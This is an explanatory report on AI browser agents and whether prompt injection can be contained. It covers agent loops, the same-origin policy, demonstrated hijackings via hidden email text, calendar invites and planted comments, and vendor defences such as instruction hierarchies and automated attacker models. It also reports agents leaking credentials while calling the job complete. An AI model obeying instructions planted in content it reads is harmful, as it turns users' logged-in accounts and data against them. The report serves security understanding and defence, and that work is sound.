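# Can AI browsers be made secure enough for mainstream use, and who should answer for their failures?

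## How an AI browser works and how a web page can hijack it

An AI browser lets a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read web pages and act on them for the user. It can be a web browser, a browser extension or an app with a built-in browser. The user types a request, such as "book a table for four on Friday", and the software opens pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms until it finishes or gets stuck. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Opera have all released AI browsers, most of them since mid-2025.

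In all of these products, the model receives the user's request and the text of the page together and has no dependable way to tell them apart. Anyone who can put words on a page therefore has some chance of steering software that is often signed in to the user's accounts.

### The agent's loop

An AI browser works through a browser agent, which consists of a model and the code that feeds it pages and carries out its choices. The agent runs in a loop.

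1. The user states a task. The software sends it to the model along with standing instructions from the vendor, the company that supplies the AI browser.
2. Code captures the current page as text, as a screenshot, or both. Microsoft, in *Browse with Copilot*, its help page for the agent in the Edge browser, describes screenshots. OpenAI, in *Codex Chrome extension*, lists page text as well as screenshots among the material that can reach its model.
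3. The model chooses an action, for instance clicking a particular button or typing a name into a field.
4. The browser performs it. Chrome's agent uses simulated mouse and keyboard input, according to Jacobs, in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*.
5. The page changes, the code captures the new state, and the model chooses again.

Between steps, the software keeps a running record of the user's instructions, what the agent observed and how it responded. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the interaction history. The model needs it to keep track of its task, but it also means that whatever the agent read on one website remains in the model's input when it moves to the next.

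AI browsers differ in where they carry out the agent's work. Jacobs reports that Chrome streams the agent's page interactions to Google's servers, while Microsoft says Copilot's actions run locally in the browser. This difference matters little for hijacking, which depends on which text reaches the model and what the browser will then do in the user's name.

### Logged-in sessions and the same-origin policy

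When a person signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site then treats whatever the browser sends as coming from the account holder. This state, called a logged-in session, can last for weeks.

An agent working inside the browser inherits the user's logged-in sessions. Microsoft says Copilot can access cookies, so it is automatically signed in wherever the user already is, unless the user first deletes the cookies or starts a fresh browser profile. Microsoft does block the agent from saved passwords, autofill data and wallet information. Similarly, Kamil (2026) reports in *Google Expands Gemini In Chrome For US Subscribers With Auto Browse* that Chrome's agent can, with permission, sign in through Google's password manager without giving the model direct access to the passwords. This protects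 the passwords but doesn't limit what the agent can do once it is signed in.

A browser usually holds many sessions at once, perhaps a bank in one tab and a hobby forum in another. The rule that stops the forum's code from reading the bank balance is the same-origin policy, and it rests on a strict definition. A page's origin is the combination of three parts of its web address:

origin = (scheme, host name, port)

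The scheme is "http" or "https", the host name is the site's name, and the port is a number that identifies a channel on the server. A script (program code that runs inside a page) may read another page's data only if the two pages match on all three. In examples from Wang and colleagues, a script may read data from another page in the same folder of the same site, but not from a page whose address switches from http to https, drops the "www" from the host name, or uses port 8080 instead of port 80.

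The policy restricts scripts, not people. A user who copies an account number from the bank's page and pastes it into the forum breaks no rule, because the user saw the data and decided to move it. A browser agent can make the same transfer without any person deciding on it. It reads the bank's page as displayed, keeps the number in its interaction history, goes to the forum and types the number there. The browser has nothing to check, because no script on one page has accessed the other.

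This can go wrong without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a page that embeds a second page, from a different origin, in a frame. Scripts on the outer page cannot read the frame, but if the user asks the agent to summarise everything visible and write the summary into a text box on the outer page, the framed content ends up in the outer page. An attacker can also cause such a transfer on purpose, without a malicious script, by placing text on the receiving page that leads the agent to fetch something from its history and write it there.

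### From planted text to unwanted action

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content the agent reads, to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. An agent is hijacked when it carries out those instructions. The attack works because language models cannot distinguish data from instructions, as the security firm Trail of Bits writes in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. Properly written conventional software keeps a reader's comment separate from the program that displays it. A language model receives everything as one body of input, and its makers trained it to follow instructions.

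In Microsoft's example of the danger, a user asks Copilot to order the ingredients for a recipe, and hidden text on the page directs Copilot to another site to collect sensitive information.

Suppose Ana is looking at a pancake recipe and asks her agent to put the ingredients in her supermarket basket. Under the recipe, a stranger has left a comment addressed to AI assistants, claiming that the dish also needs twelve pineapples. The agent's code captures the page, including the comment, and adds it to the interaction history near Ana's request. The model then writes a shopping list. It may well ignore the comment, but if it doesn't, the list will include twelve pineapples along with the flour, milk and eggs. The agent opens the supermarket's website, where Ana signed in last week, and the browser sends her cookie. The agent then searches for each item and clicks to add it. The supermarket's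 server receives ordinary requests from Ana's session and adds the items to her basket.

The only failure was that the model treated the stranger's sentence as part of its task. The stranger never touched Ana's computer or learned her password, and no malicious code ran. The login was valid, the same-origin policy had no script to stop, and the site operators (the businesses that run the recipe site and the supermarket) saw nothing unusual.

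The stranger also didn't need to own the recipe site. Wang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who controls a whole page from one who can only post on it. Trail of Bits points out that any site showing content from other users is exposed, including Reddit, LinkedIn, Slack and Wikipedia. This weakens the common advice to start with trusted sites, which Microsoft gives new users, because a reputable site can still consist mostly of text posted by strangers.

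### What makes a hijacking costly

Twelve unwanted pineapples are a nuisance, but Ana can take them out of the basket. Serious losses require three things together: untrusted content, which carries the attacker's instructions; private data or accounts, which are valuable to the attacker; and a way to act or send data out.

In Trail of Bits' threat model for these products, an attacker can do more damage when the agent has more capabilities. With injection alone, the attacker can plant false information in the agent's answers. If the agent can also send requests to outside servers, the attacker can obtain the contents of the conversation. If it can also retrieve material from sites where the user is signed in, the attacker can obtain that material the same way. The firm demonstrated attacks at each level on several products, which it did not name.

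Stopping a hijacked browser from leaking data is harder than it sounds. Trail of Bits counts every tool that can make a web request as a possible route for leaks, since opening an address sends data to a server. An attack can also do immediate harm without leaking anything, by using the user's logged-in session to make a purchase or send a message to their employer.

Removing any one ingredient would greatly reduce the problem. The agent could run signed out, read only pages that no stranger can write on, or summarise without being able to click or load anything. But vendors are selling the combination. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, and concedes that this removes much of the convenience that attracts people.

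### The products in December 2026

Most of these products began as assistants that read web pages and later became agents that also act for the user. The reading features are widely available, but vendors mostly charge for the agent features, and the two largest vendors limit them to a few countries.

Google has built Gemini, its AI model and assistant, into Chrome, where it can draw on up to ten open tabs (Rijo, 2026, *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews*). The agent, "auto browse", launched in January 2026 for American subscribers to Google's two more expensive AI plans. Jacobs gives the daily limits as 20 tasks on the cheaper of the two and 200 on the other. In August, auto browse was rolling out to subscribers on Android phones in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*), and in October it reached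 desktops in India (Cubbins, 2026, *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*). Most recently, on 3 December, Google opened it to the lower-priced AI Plus plan. That plan is sold in more than 160 countries and territories, but *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) notes that the expansion covers only the United States and India.

Microsoft began testing a "Copilot Mode" for Edge in July 2025. It has since dropped the name because, as Engadget reports in *Microsoft is retiring Copilot Mode on Edge*, the functions, including comparing open tabs, are now part of the browser itself. A separate feature lets Copilot click and type. Microsoft describes it as experimental and as rolling out to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States. The company advises new users to avoid using it for banking, card details, medical records or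 government identity numbers.

Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a browser called Comet. Its assistant can book hotels, send emails and complete purchases, according to *Perplexity set to release Comet AI browser for iPhones on March 11* (Shrivastava, 2026), which also lists versions for Mac, Windows and Android. An iPad version followed in April, according to *Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Is Now Available On iPad* (ETV Bharat, 2026). In September, Perplexity began requiring usage credits for Comet's control of the browser, and *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026) describes a backlash from paying subscribers. Opera's Neon, launched in 2025, is also a separate browser with an agent inside. Anthropic instead offers its Claude model as an extension to Chrome.

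OpenAI has tried both. It launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, and announced on 9 July 2026 that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to two replacements, the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The app has a built-in browser that keeps its own cookies and logins, separate from the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The extension works inside the user's everyday Chrome, with its existing sessions. OpenAI also runs a cloud browser on its own servers for tasks that continue in the background.

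OpenAI presented the closure of Atlas as a merger of products. James Sun of its browser team credited the new features to lessons from people who had taken "a leap of faith on a new browser", in a post that Android Authority quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) took much the same view and grouped the closure with others made to refocus the company, though it also mentioned that researchers had recently tricked Atlas and five other AI browsers into leaking credentials. Security is unlikely to have been the reason for the closure, even though a vendor might prefer not to admit it, because OpenAI then gave its agent more access to people's accounts. On 15 October it updated the Chrome extension so that ChatGPT can read a user's open tabs and, in its "Work" mode, send messages and fill in forms,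 as Engadget describes in *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs* (2026).

That extension also has the best available user count. Its Chrome extension store page showed about 7 million users in October (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*) and 8 million in a later report (OKdiario, *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome*, 2026). The figure overstates how many people let an agent act for them, because anyone can install the extension but the Work mode requires an eligible subscription (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT gagne de nouveaux pouvoirs sur Chrome, votre productivité va décoller*). There are no reliable public counts for Comet, Gemini in Chrome or Copilot in Edge, so nobody outside the vendors can say how many agents are working in logged-in accounts on a given day.

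Can vendors contain prompt injection well enough for ordinary people to let an agent handle their email, shopping and banking? And when an agent spends money or gives away data on a stranger's instructions, who should bear the loss: the user who delegated the task, the vendor that built the agent, the banks, card networks and shops that handled the payment, or whoever breached a duty set by a regulator?

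## The case that AI browsers are not ready for the public

Sceptics think vendors cannot contain prompt injection well enough, at least in an agent that is signed in to accounts people care about. Their main objection is that the agent gives all of the user's permissions to a model that can't reliably tell instructions from data. This concerns them more than slow patching or how easily current models are fooled. If they are right, the design itself makes hijacking possible, and better training can make it rarer but won't end it.

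### The missing boundary

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, published a careful version of this argument in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem that the industry learned to fix.

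Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. A badly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and may be able to read or change everything stored there. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. Researchers described this attack, called SQL injection, in the 1990s, but developers were slow to adopt such defences. By David C's account, the attacks peaked around 2010, and they are now rare on websites.

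Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model has no such built-in separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, whether they came from the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request or a stranger's comment. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, mark the untrusted parts, or scan for likely attacks. David C objects that these methods all impose a distinction that the technology itself doesn't make. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. OpenAI conceded much of this in December 2025, when it said that such flaws were "unlikely to ever" be fully solved in these browsers, as CyberScoop reports.

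David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Ana's shopping agent fits this description because the stranger who commented on the recipe had no access to her supermarket account, but the agent did. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't fully fix the model, so they should limit how often it goes wrong and how much damage it can do.

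One rule he recommends came out of an exchange between Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. The stranger couldn't do anything in Ana's supermarket account, so after reading the stranger's comment, her agent couldn't either. This would keep the agent safe but prevent it from doing the shopping she had asked for.

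A browser agent usually has access to far more than a shopping basket. Soon after Atlas launched, George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that a hijacked agent could take all of a user's emails or open their Facebook account and copy the messages.

None of this quite proves that the public should stay away from AI browsers. David C writes about systems built on language models in general, and he concludes that a system may be a poor use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Whether that applies to an agent with access to a bank account depends on how often attacks succeed and how much harm they do, and the lack of a boundary does not establish either. The public still uses email even though phishing (tricking people with fake messages) can't be eliminated either.

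Sceptics have decent replies to the phishing comparison. David Kohlbrenner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, says agents are still open to attacks that wouldn't fool human users. A text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool other copies too, so an attacker can reuse it on many customers of the same product. Willison has also argued that nobody can hold software to account. A human assistant who sends the client list to a stranger can explain what happened, lose the job or face a lawsuit, and most assistants are careful partly for that reason. An agent can't be fired or sued, so the consequences fall on people or companies that may not have seen it make the decision.

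### Gartner's advice to employers

In December 2025, these worries led the research firm Gartner to tell companies' chief information security officers to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future". Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes this instruction from the firm's report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner complained that default settings put user experience ahead of security. It listed prompt injection among the dangers, along with agents that give login details to phishing sites. It also worried about agents that take wrong actions because of bad reasoning, agents that make expensive mistaken purchases for the company, and employees who have the browser complete their compulsory security training. These last three dangers don't require an attacker and would remain even if prompt injection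 were completely solved, so Gartner's case is broader than the argument about boundaries and less specific to it.

Gartner's advice to block AI browsers for now is easier for a company to follow than for a household. An employer can enforce a block, and it has client data and trade secrets to lose if it doesn't. The advice also predates some current products, including Chrome's agent. Gartner recommended waiting because it judged that companies could not yet manage the risks, so whether the advice still applies should depend on evidence about particular products.

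### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Franziska Roesner and her colleague Kohlbrenner supplied some of that evidence in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). They tested seven AI browsers in late January and early February 2026. They assumed that somebody would fool the agent and examined what the surrounding browser would still prevent, mostly setting aside how hard the agent is to fool.

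The researchers built test pages on separate domains, so that a page from one origin could contain a frame showing a page from another. They then questioned each agent by hand to find out whether it could describe what was in the frame, whether it could read what the user had typed, even in a password field that displays only dots, and whether it would type into a page when the user asked. Finally, they told each agent to do whatever the page instructed, as a crude stand-in for a prompt injection. They tested Atlas twice, because its agent mode could do things that its ordinary chat mode could not.

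| Browser | Read a frame from another origin | Read a masked password | Typed into a page at the user's request | Typed into a page on the page's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes, in logged-in mode | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes, in auto browse | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
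| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

An agent that can both read across origins and type is dangerous because it can carry data from one site to another. Atlas in agent mode, Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet all had both abilities. Browsers had enforced the same-origin policy in ordinary code, but in these products it depends on a model's judgement. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

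The researchers completed the theft on Atlas in two ways: the outer page obtained the contents of a frame inside it, and a frame obtained the contents of the page around it. The second is more worrying because sites that hold sensitive data generally don't let unrelated sites display them in a frame, while plenty of ordinary sites carry frames from advertisers. The university compares it to an advert on an email site stealing information from the user's emails.

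In Claude, Gemini and Comet, the researchers found the conditions for the same theft but no working injection. The agents refused a crude test injection, and the researchers didn't try a cleverer one. The study is therefore good evidence of what a hijacked agent could do in these browsers, but little evidence of how hard it is to hijack one.

OpenAI declined the report because it didn't contain a full end-to-end prompt injection. The study mainly tested what happens once the model's resistance fails, though the objection would be reasonable for a test of the resistance itself. Google, Microsoft and Brave acknowledged the findings and discussed them with the researchers. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity hadn't replied when the paper came out, though the university's later account lists Perplexity as having declined.

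Roesner and Kohlbrenner were particularly uneasy about Claude for Chrome, and they single it out for caution on the study's website. It was the only product tested that could run new code inside a web page, including inside a frame from another origin. They showed how an attacker might use this to forge a user's actions on another site, though again without a working injection.

The researchers also found a weakness that doesn't depend on the agent following an attacker's instructions. Several agents kept a memory of earlier conversations and mixed up material from different sites. When asked which animals a fictional Alice liked, Comet combined answers from pages the researchers had visited throughout their experiments. If a user opened a fake bank page with a false telephone number, the agent might identify the page as fake at the time, yet give the user that number weeks later when asked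 how to ring the bank. The researchers didn't carry out this fraud, but they had seen Atlas mix up information from different tabs.

The browsers whose agents had the fewest capabilities did best. Firefox gave its model only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. Edge's result may be out of date, because the Copilot tested couldn't click or type and Microsoft now offers a version that can. Atlas no longer exists. The general finding has held up better than the ranking. Wang and colleagues, working separately, built a benchmark for same-origin policy breaches and found that AI browsers committed them frequently, both under attack and during benign tasks.

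Microsoft helped fund the Washington research through gifts, and its browser came out among the safer ones, but the researchers have published their test pages, so others can check the results. In the university's announcement, Kohlbrenner said, "Browser agents aren't ready for the public." The paper recommends that users avoid these products for now, while the website asks them to "proceed with caution".

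### From an email or a comment to a stolen account

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, has published attacks that start where the Washington study mostly stopped, at the point where planted text hijacks the agent. Like most such research, these demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but the researchers choose which accounts are logged in and what the victim asks for, and they can revise the attack until it works. Other evidence covers how often attacks succeed in controlled tests and whether criminals use them.

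In March 2026 Zenity disclosed two attacks on Comet that began with a calendar invitation. The invitation showed a person a meeting time, but its full text included the attacker's instructions, which the agent read when the user asked it to accept the meeting. Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser* reports that the hijacked agent could then browse folders on the user's computer and open sensitive files. If the user was already signed in to the password manager 1Password, the agent could also take over the user's vault of stored logins. CyberScoop reports that the agent could extract secrets or change passwords while showing the user a harmless answer.

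Perplexity had the report in 2025 and issued a fix in February 2026, before the disclosure. According to Zenity, 1Password said the fault lay in how Comet carried out actions, not in its own product. To 1Password, the agent's actions presumably looked the same as the customer's.

At the Black Hat security conference in August, Zenity presented more than 20 issues across products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. It named Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge, and said the outcomes ranged from quiet data theft to running the attacker's code on the victim's machine. The company calls the attacks "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything malicious. The user still has to ask the agent to do something, but the request can be as ordinary as summarising the inbox.

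The Atlas attack started with a comment planted on X. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes a user asking the agent to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post. The comment sent the agent to a page with further instructions. The agent then opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it. WhatsApp's encryption did not stop the attack because the messages came from the user's own session.

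In a second demonstration, Atlas changed the delivery address on an Amazon account and put a tablet in the basket. OpenAI's controls stopped the agent from completing the purchase, but the researchers got the order placed through Amazon's AI shopping assistant, Rufus. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that Rufus needed no manipulation and carried out what looked like a customer's request. OpenAI could not restrict Amazon's assistant, which will make it harder to say whose failure the purchase was.

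Zenity's researchers said Atlas had the most protections of the products they tested and that the others were easier to compromise, according to Gulf News and The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, which draws on reporting by Wired. A sceptic can fairly take this as a bad sign for the rest of the market.

Against Claude in Chrome, Zenity used an email containing text that the user could not see. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, Claude followed the hidden text and ran the attacker's code inside the user's logged-in session. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had worried about this very capability. SecurityWeek lists what followed:

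- The attacker could copy the contents of the inbox.
- The attacker could share every file in the user's Google Drive with an outside account.
- The attacker could take over the user's Slack and X accounts, by starting a login or password reset and having the agent collect the verification code from Gmail.

The last of these is especially bad for ordinary users, who have learned to rely on codes sent by email. Those codes protect an account only from someone who can't read the email, and in this case the agent could read it.

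Zenity reported the Claude findings in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classified them as "informative", a label companies use for reports they have noted but don't consider a vulnerability to fix. SecurityWeek described both the Claude and the Atlas attacks as unpatched in August. OpenAI disputes this for Atlas, saying it deployed an update earlier in the year and extended the protections to the browsing features of its new ChatGPT app, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*. Both accounts could be true. The update may well have made the demonstrated attack harder, but SecurityWeek's point was that the underlying exposure is hard to patch because the attack uses the agent's intended ability to read one site and act on another.

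### One page against six agents

LayerX, another security company, tested one attack on six products in June 2026: Atlas, Comet, the Claude extension, and the smaller browsers Genspark, Sigma and Fellou. According to eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI*, LayerX named the attack after BioShock, a video game whose main character has been conditioned to follow orders.

A single web page led all six agents to the victim's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and they copied login details for other computers and passed them to the attacker. None flagged a theft, and they reported the job as a completed objective, according to The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*. The headline somewhat overstates the experiment, in which LayerX used a harmless text file in place of real secrets. But the attack's success on every product tested suggests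 a shared weakness, since six companies are unlikely to have made the same programming mistake.

According to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*, OpenAI fixed Atlas, Anthropic issued a patch that reportedly didn't work, Perplexity declined to act, and the three smaller companies didn't respond. PointGuard AI is a security vendor, so its account of other companies' failures calls for some caution.

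The people finding the flaws also have commercial interests. LayerX sells protection for AI browsers and has announced that Akamai, a large internet infrastructure company, is acquiring it. Zenity's customers are companies worried about AI agents. Such firms have good reason to look for frightening results, give them memorable names and say less about the attempts that failed. This should lower confidence in their general claims about how dangerous the products are. It's a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks worked, because browser makers wouldn't normally ship fixes for attacks that didn't.

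### Bugs and design choices

Some attacks on AI browsers exploit ordinary bugs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one in Gemini in Chrome that a malicious browser extension could use. Such an attack would come through software the user had installed, rather than text on a page. Unit 42's article on the flaw recommends a rival browser that Palo Alto Networks sells. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-0628, and Google released a fix in early January 2026, before Unit 42 published the article. The security industry is supposed to work this way. Somebody finds a mistake, the vendor corrects it, and users who update no longer have the problem.

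Michael Bargury (2026), Zenity's co-founder, argues in *PleaseFix* that most of the weaknesses his team found in AI browsers are "design choices, not vulnerabilities." He names one for each product. Atlas breaks the same-origin policy. Gemini and Edge let the agent contact programs running on the user's own computer. Comet allows access to the user's files, and Claude can run scripts on any website. He says the main protection in each case is the model's safety training.

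He overstates the contrast a little. Perplexity's fix for the Comet attacks shows that a vendor can withdraw or narrow a dangerous power once it is reported. But his argument does explain why researchers have found reporting these problems so frustrating, since a company that regards cross-site access as the purpose of its product has little to fix when someone reports it. Trail of Bits left the products in its study unnamed because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement in which a researcher and a company agree on when to publish.

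Sceptics disagree about how long their warning should last. Gartner said "for now", and Kohlbrenner thinks the products "may get there in time". David C is less optimistic, arguing that a better model would still receive everything as one stream of tokens. On his view, waiting helps only if vendors use the time to change what a hijacked agent can do.

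## The vendors' case that the risk can be managed by constant hardening

OpenAI and Google both accept that training alone won't eliminate prompt injection, but both sell browser agents. They argue that a vendor can make attacks difficult and expensive enough to protect most users. A criminal who spends weeks on an attack that the next update blocks may decide that tricking people directly pays better.

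OpenAI made this argument clearly in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published in December, two months after the browser launched. The company admitted that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared the problem to online scams. It hoped to keep reducing the risk until people could trust the agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

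### Teaching the agent whose instructions count

One way to harden an agent is to train its model to give some parts of its input more authority than others. OpenAI calls this ranking the "instruction hierarchy". The vendor's standing instructions come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Web pages and other material the agent retrieves come last.

OpenAI trained the model to consider whether an instruction on a web page fits the goals of those ranked above it. In the 2024 paper that introduced the hierarchy, its researchers rejected the simplest rule, ignoring all such instructions, because some are harmless and ignoring them can make the product worse, as Willison (2024) explained. For example, if a supermarket's website tells customers to choose a delivery slot before paying, Ana's shopping agent should choose one.

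This works best when the attacker's instruction openly conflicts with the user's. A recipe comment telling the agent to email Ana's contacts, for example, has nothing to do with her shopping. The comment claiming that the pancakes need twelve pineapples is harder to recognize as an attack because it looks like information about the task she set.

Willison (2024) reported in July that early tests by the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that the hierarchy in one of OpenAI's smaller models did little to stop common attacks. Rehberger advised developers not to rely on the hierarchy alone to protect data or control sensitive tools.

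OpenAI has since improved the training. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of exercises for reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things and is rewarded when it does well. Each exercise gives the model a rule from a high-ranking source, and an attacking model writes a lower-ranking message to try to get the first model to break the rule. The researchers had to watch for shortcuts, since a model can also avoid breaking rules by refusing ordinary requests.

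After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, so its failures fell by almost two thirds. Guo and colleagues report little loss of ability elsewhere. A failure rate of about 6% is far too high for a security boundary, but vendors don't claim that the hierarchy is one.

### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may learn to recognise only those, and people can't write new ones fast enough to keep up. OpenAI addressed this for Atlas by training a second language model to attack the first.

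The attacker starts with a harmful goal, such as making the agent send an email the user never asked for. It writes an injection and submits it to a simulator, which runs a copy of the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's actions and private reasoning. The attacker can use this record to find where the attempt failed, then revise the injection and run the simulation again. It does this several times before submitting a final attack, and reinforcement learning rewards it for success.

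OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outsiders and considers its own access to that reasoning a major advantage. It also says its attacker can get the agent to carry out harmful tasks that take tens or even hundreds of steps, and has found strategies that human testers missed.

In one demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked Atlas to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on successful attacks and released it to all Atlas users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI says the updated agent notices the resignation attack and asks the user what to do.

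OpenAI intended to repeat this cycle indefinitely. Its attacker would find the attacks that still worked against the latest agent, and OpenAI would train the next agent on them.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger version of the attacker, called GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play, so that the attacker and the models defending against it improve together. According to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) in *GPT-Red*, the attacker earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure within the rules of the exercise, for instance by changing a single email or one part of a web page. A defending model earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. The task requirement matters because an agent that gave up at the first suspicious sentence would be very secure but not very useful.

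GPT-Red trained against many defenders at once. In early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, which would have taught the defender little about other attacks. University researchers ran into the same problem. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, rewarded their attacker for variety as well as success, then used its attacks to train two small models. In tests with six kinds of adaptive attack, the attacks succeeded in an average of 2.92% of runs against one model and 3.75% against the other. This suggests that the basic method doesn't require a computing budget as large as OpenAI's.

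GPT-Red is good at attacking. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement accompanying the research, reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from an earlier public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office that a language model ran as a small business. After practising on a simulation, it got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

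OpenAI says its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained against GPT-Red, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On the hardest direct-injection benchmark, it failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Direct injections arrive in the conversation itself, as messages trying to override higher-ranking instructions. But AI browsers mainly face indirect injections, which arrive in the web pages and emails that the agent reads, so these results don't show how well the training protects their users.

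The results for indirect attacks are good but less spectacular:

- GPT-5.6 scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's benchmarks for attacks in browsing and developer tools.
- It resisted every human-written attack from the earlier competition, once the researchers had corrected a grading error.
- When GPT-Red attacked it in that competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.
- On attacks and types of task that the researchers had deliberately kept out of its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test.

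Wallace and colleagues chose particularly strong attacks for some of the tests in the last group, and they say grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible. The model also lacked the surrounding safeguards of a finished product. Still, these tests come closest to showing how an agent will handle something new, which is what a vendor needs to know. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* objects that even a success rate of about 3.8% lets a sizable number of attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

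Wallace and colleagues themselves call robustness "far from solved". They also say GPT-Red has had less training on attacks involving images, an important gap for browser agents that work from screenshots.

OpenAI hopes that each better model will make a better attacker and help train a more robust successor. Google's experience supports part of this. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that training on attacks could make Gemini harder to hijack without noticeably harming its other abilities. It also found that models which are better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, so vendors can't rely on general progress in AI alone to provide security. Google's researchers consider training on attacks insufficient by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack.

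The approach also depends on vendors finding attacks before criminals do, and OpenAI's record on this is mixed. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack GPT-Red discovered, the "fake chain of thought", in which planted text passes for the model's own working notes. According to OpenAI, such attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and under 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that researchers outside the company independently discovered the same kind of attack. A well-funded criminal might have found it too.

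A more encouraging case came in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had produced injections that copy themselves. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that hijacked agents put the attack into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI had seen this only in simulations and said it would train future models against it, which is how hardening should work. Outside commentators, however, also wanted companies to restrict which agents can write and send things.

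### Screening pages for attacks

Vendors can also use a separate model to check each page for attempts to manipulate the agent. This model can be dedicated to detection because it doesn't also have to carry out the user's task, such as booking a hotel or answering an email.

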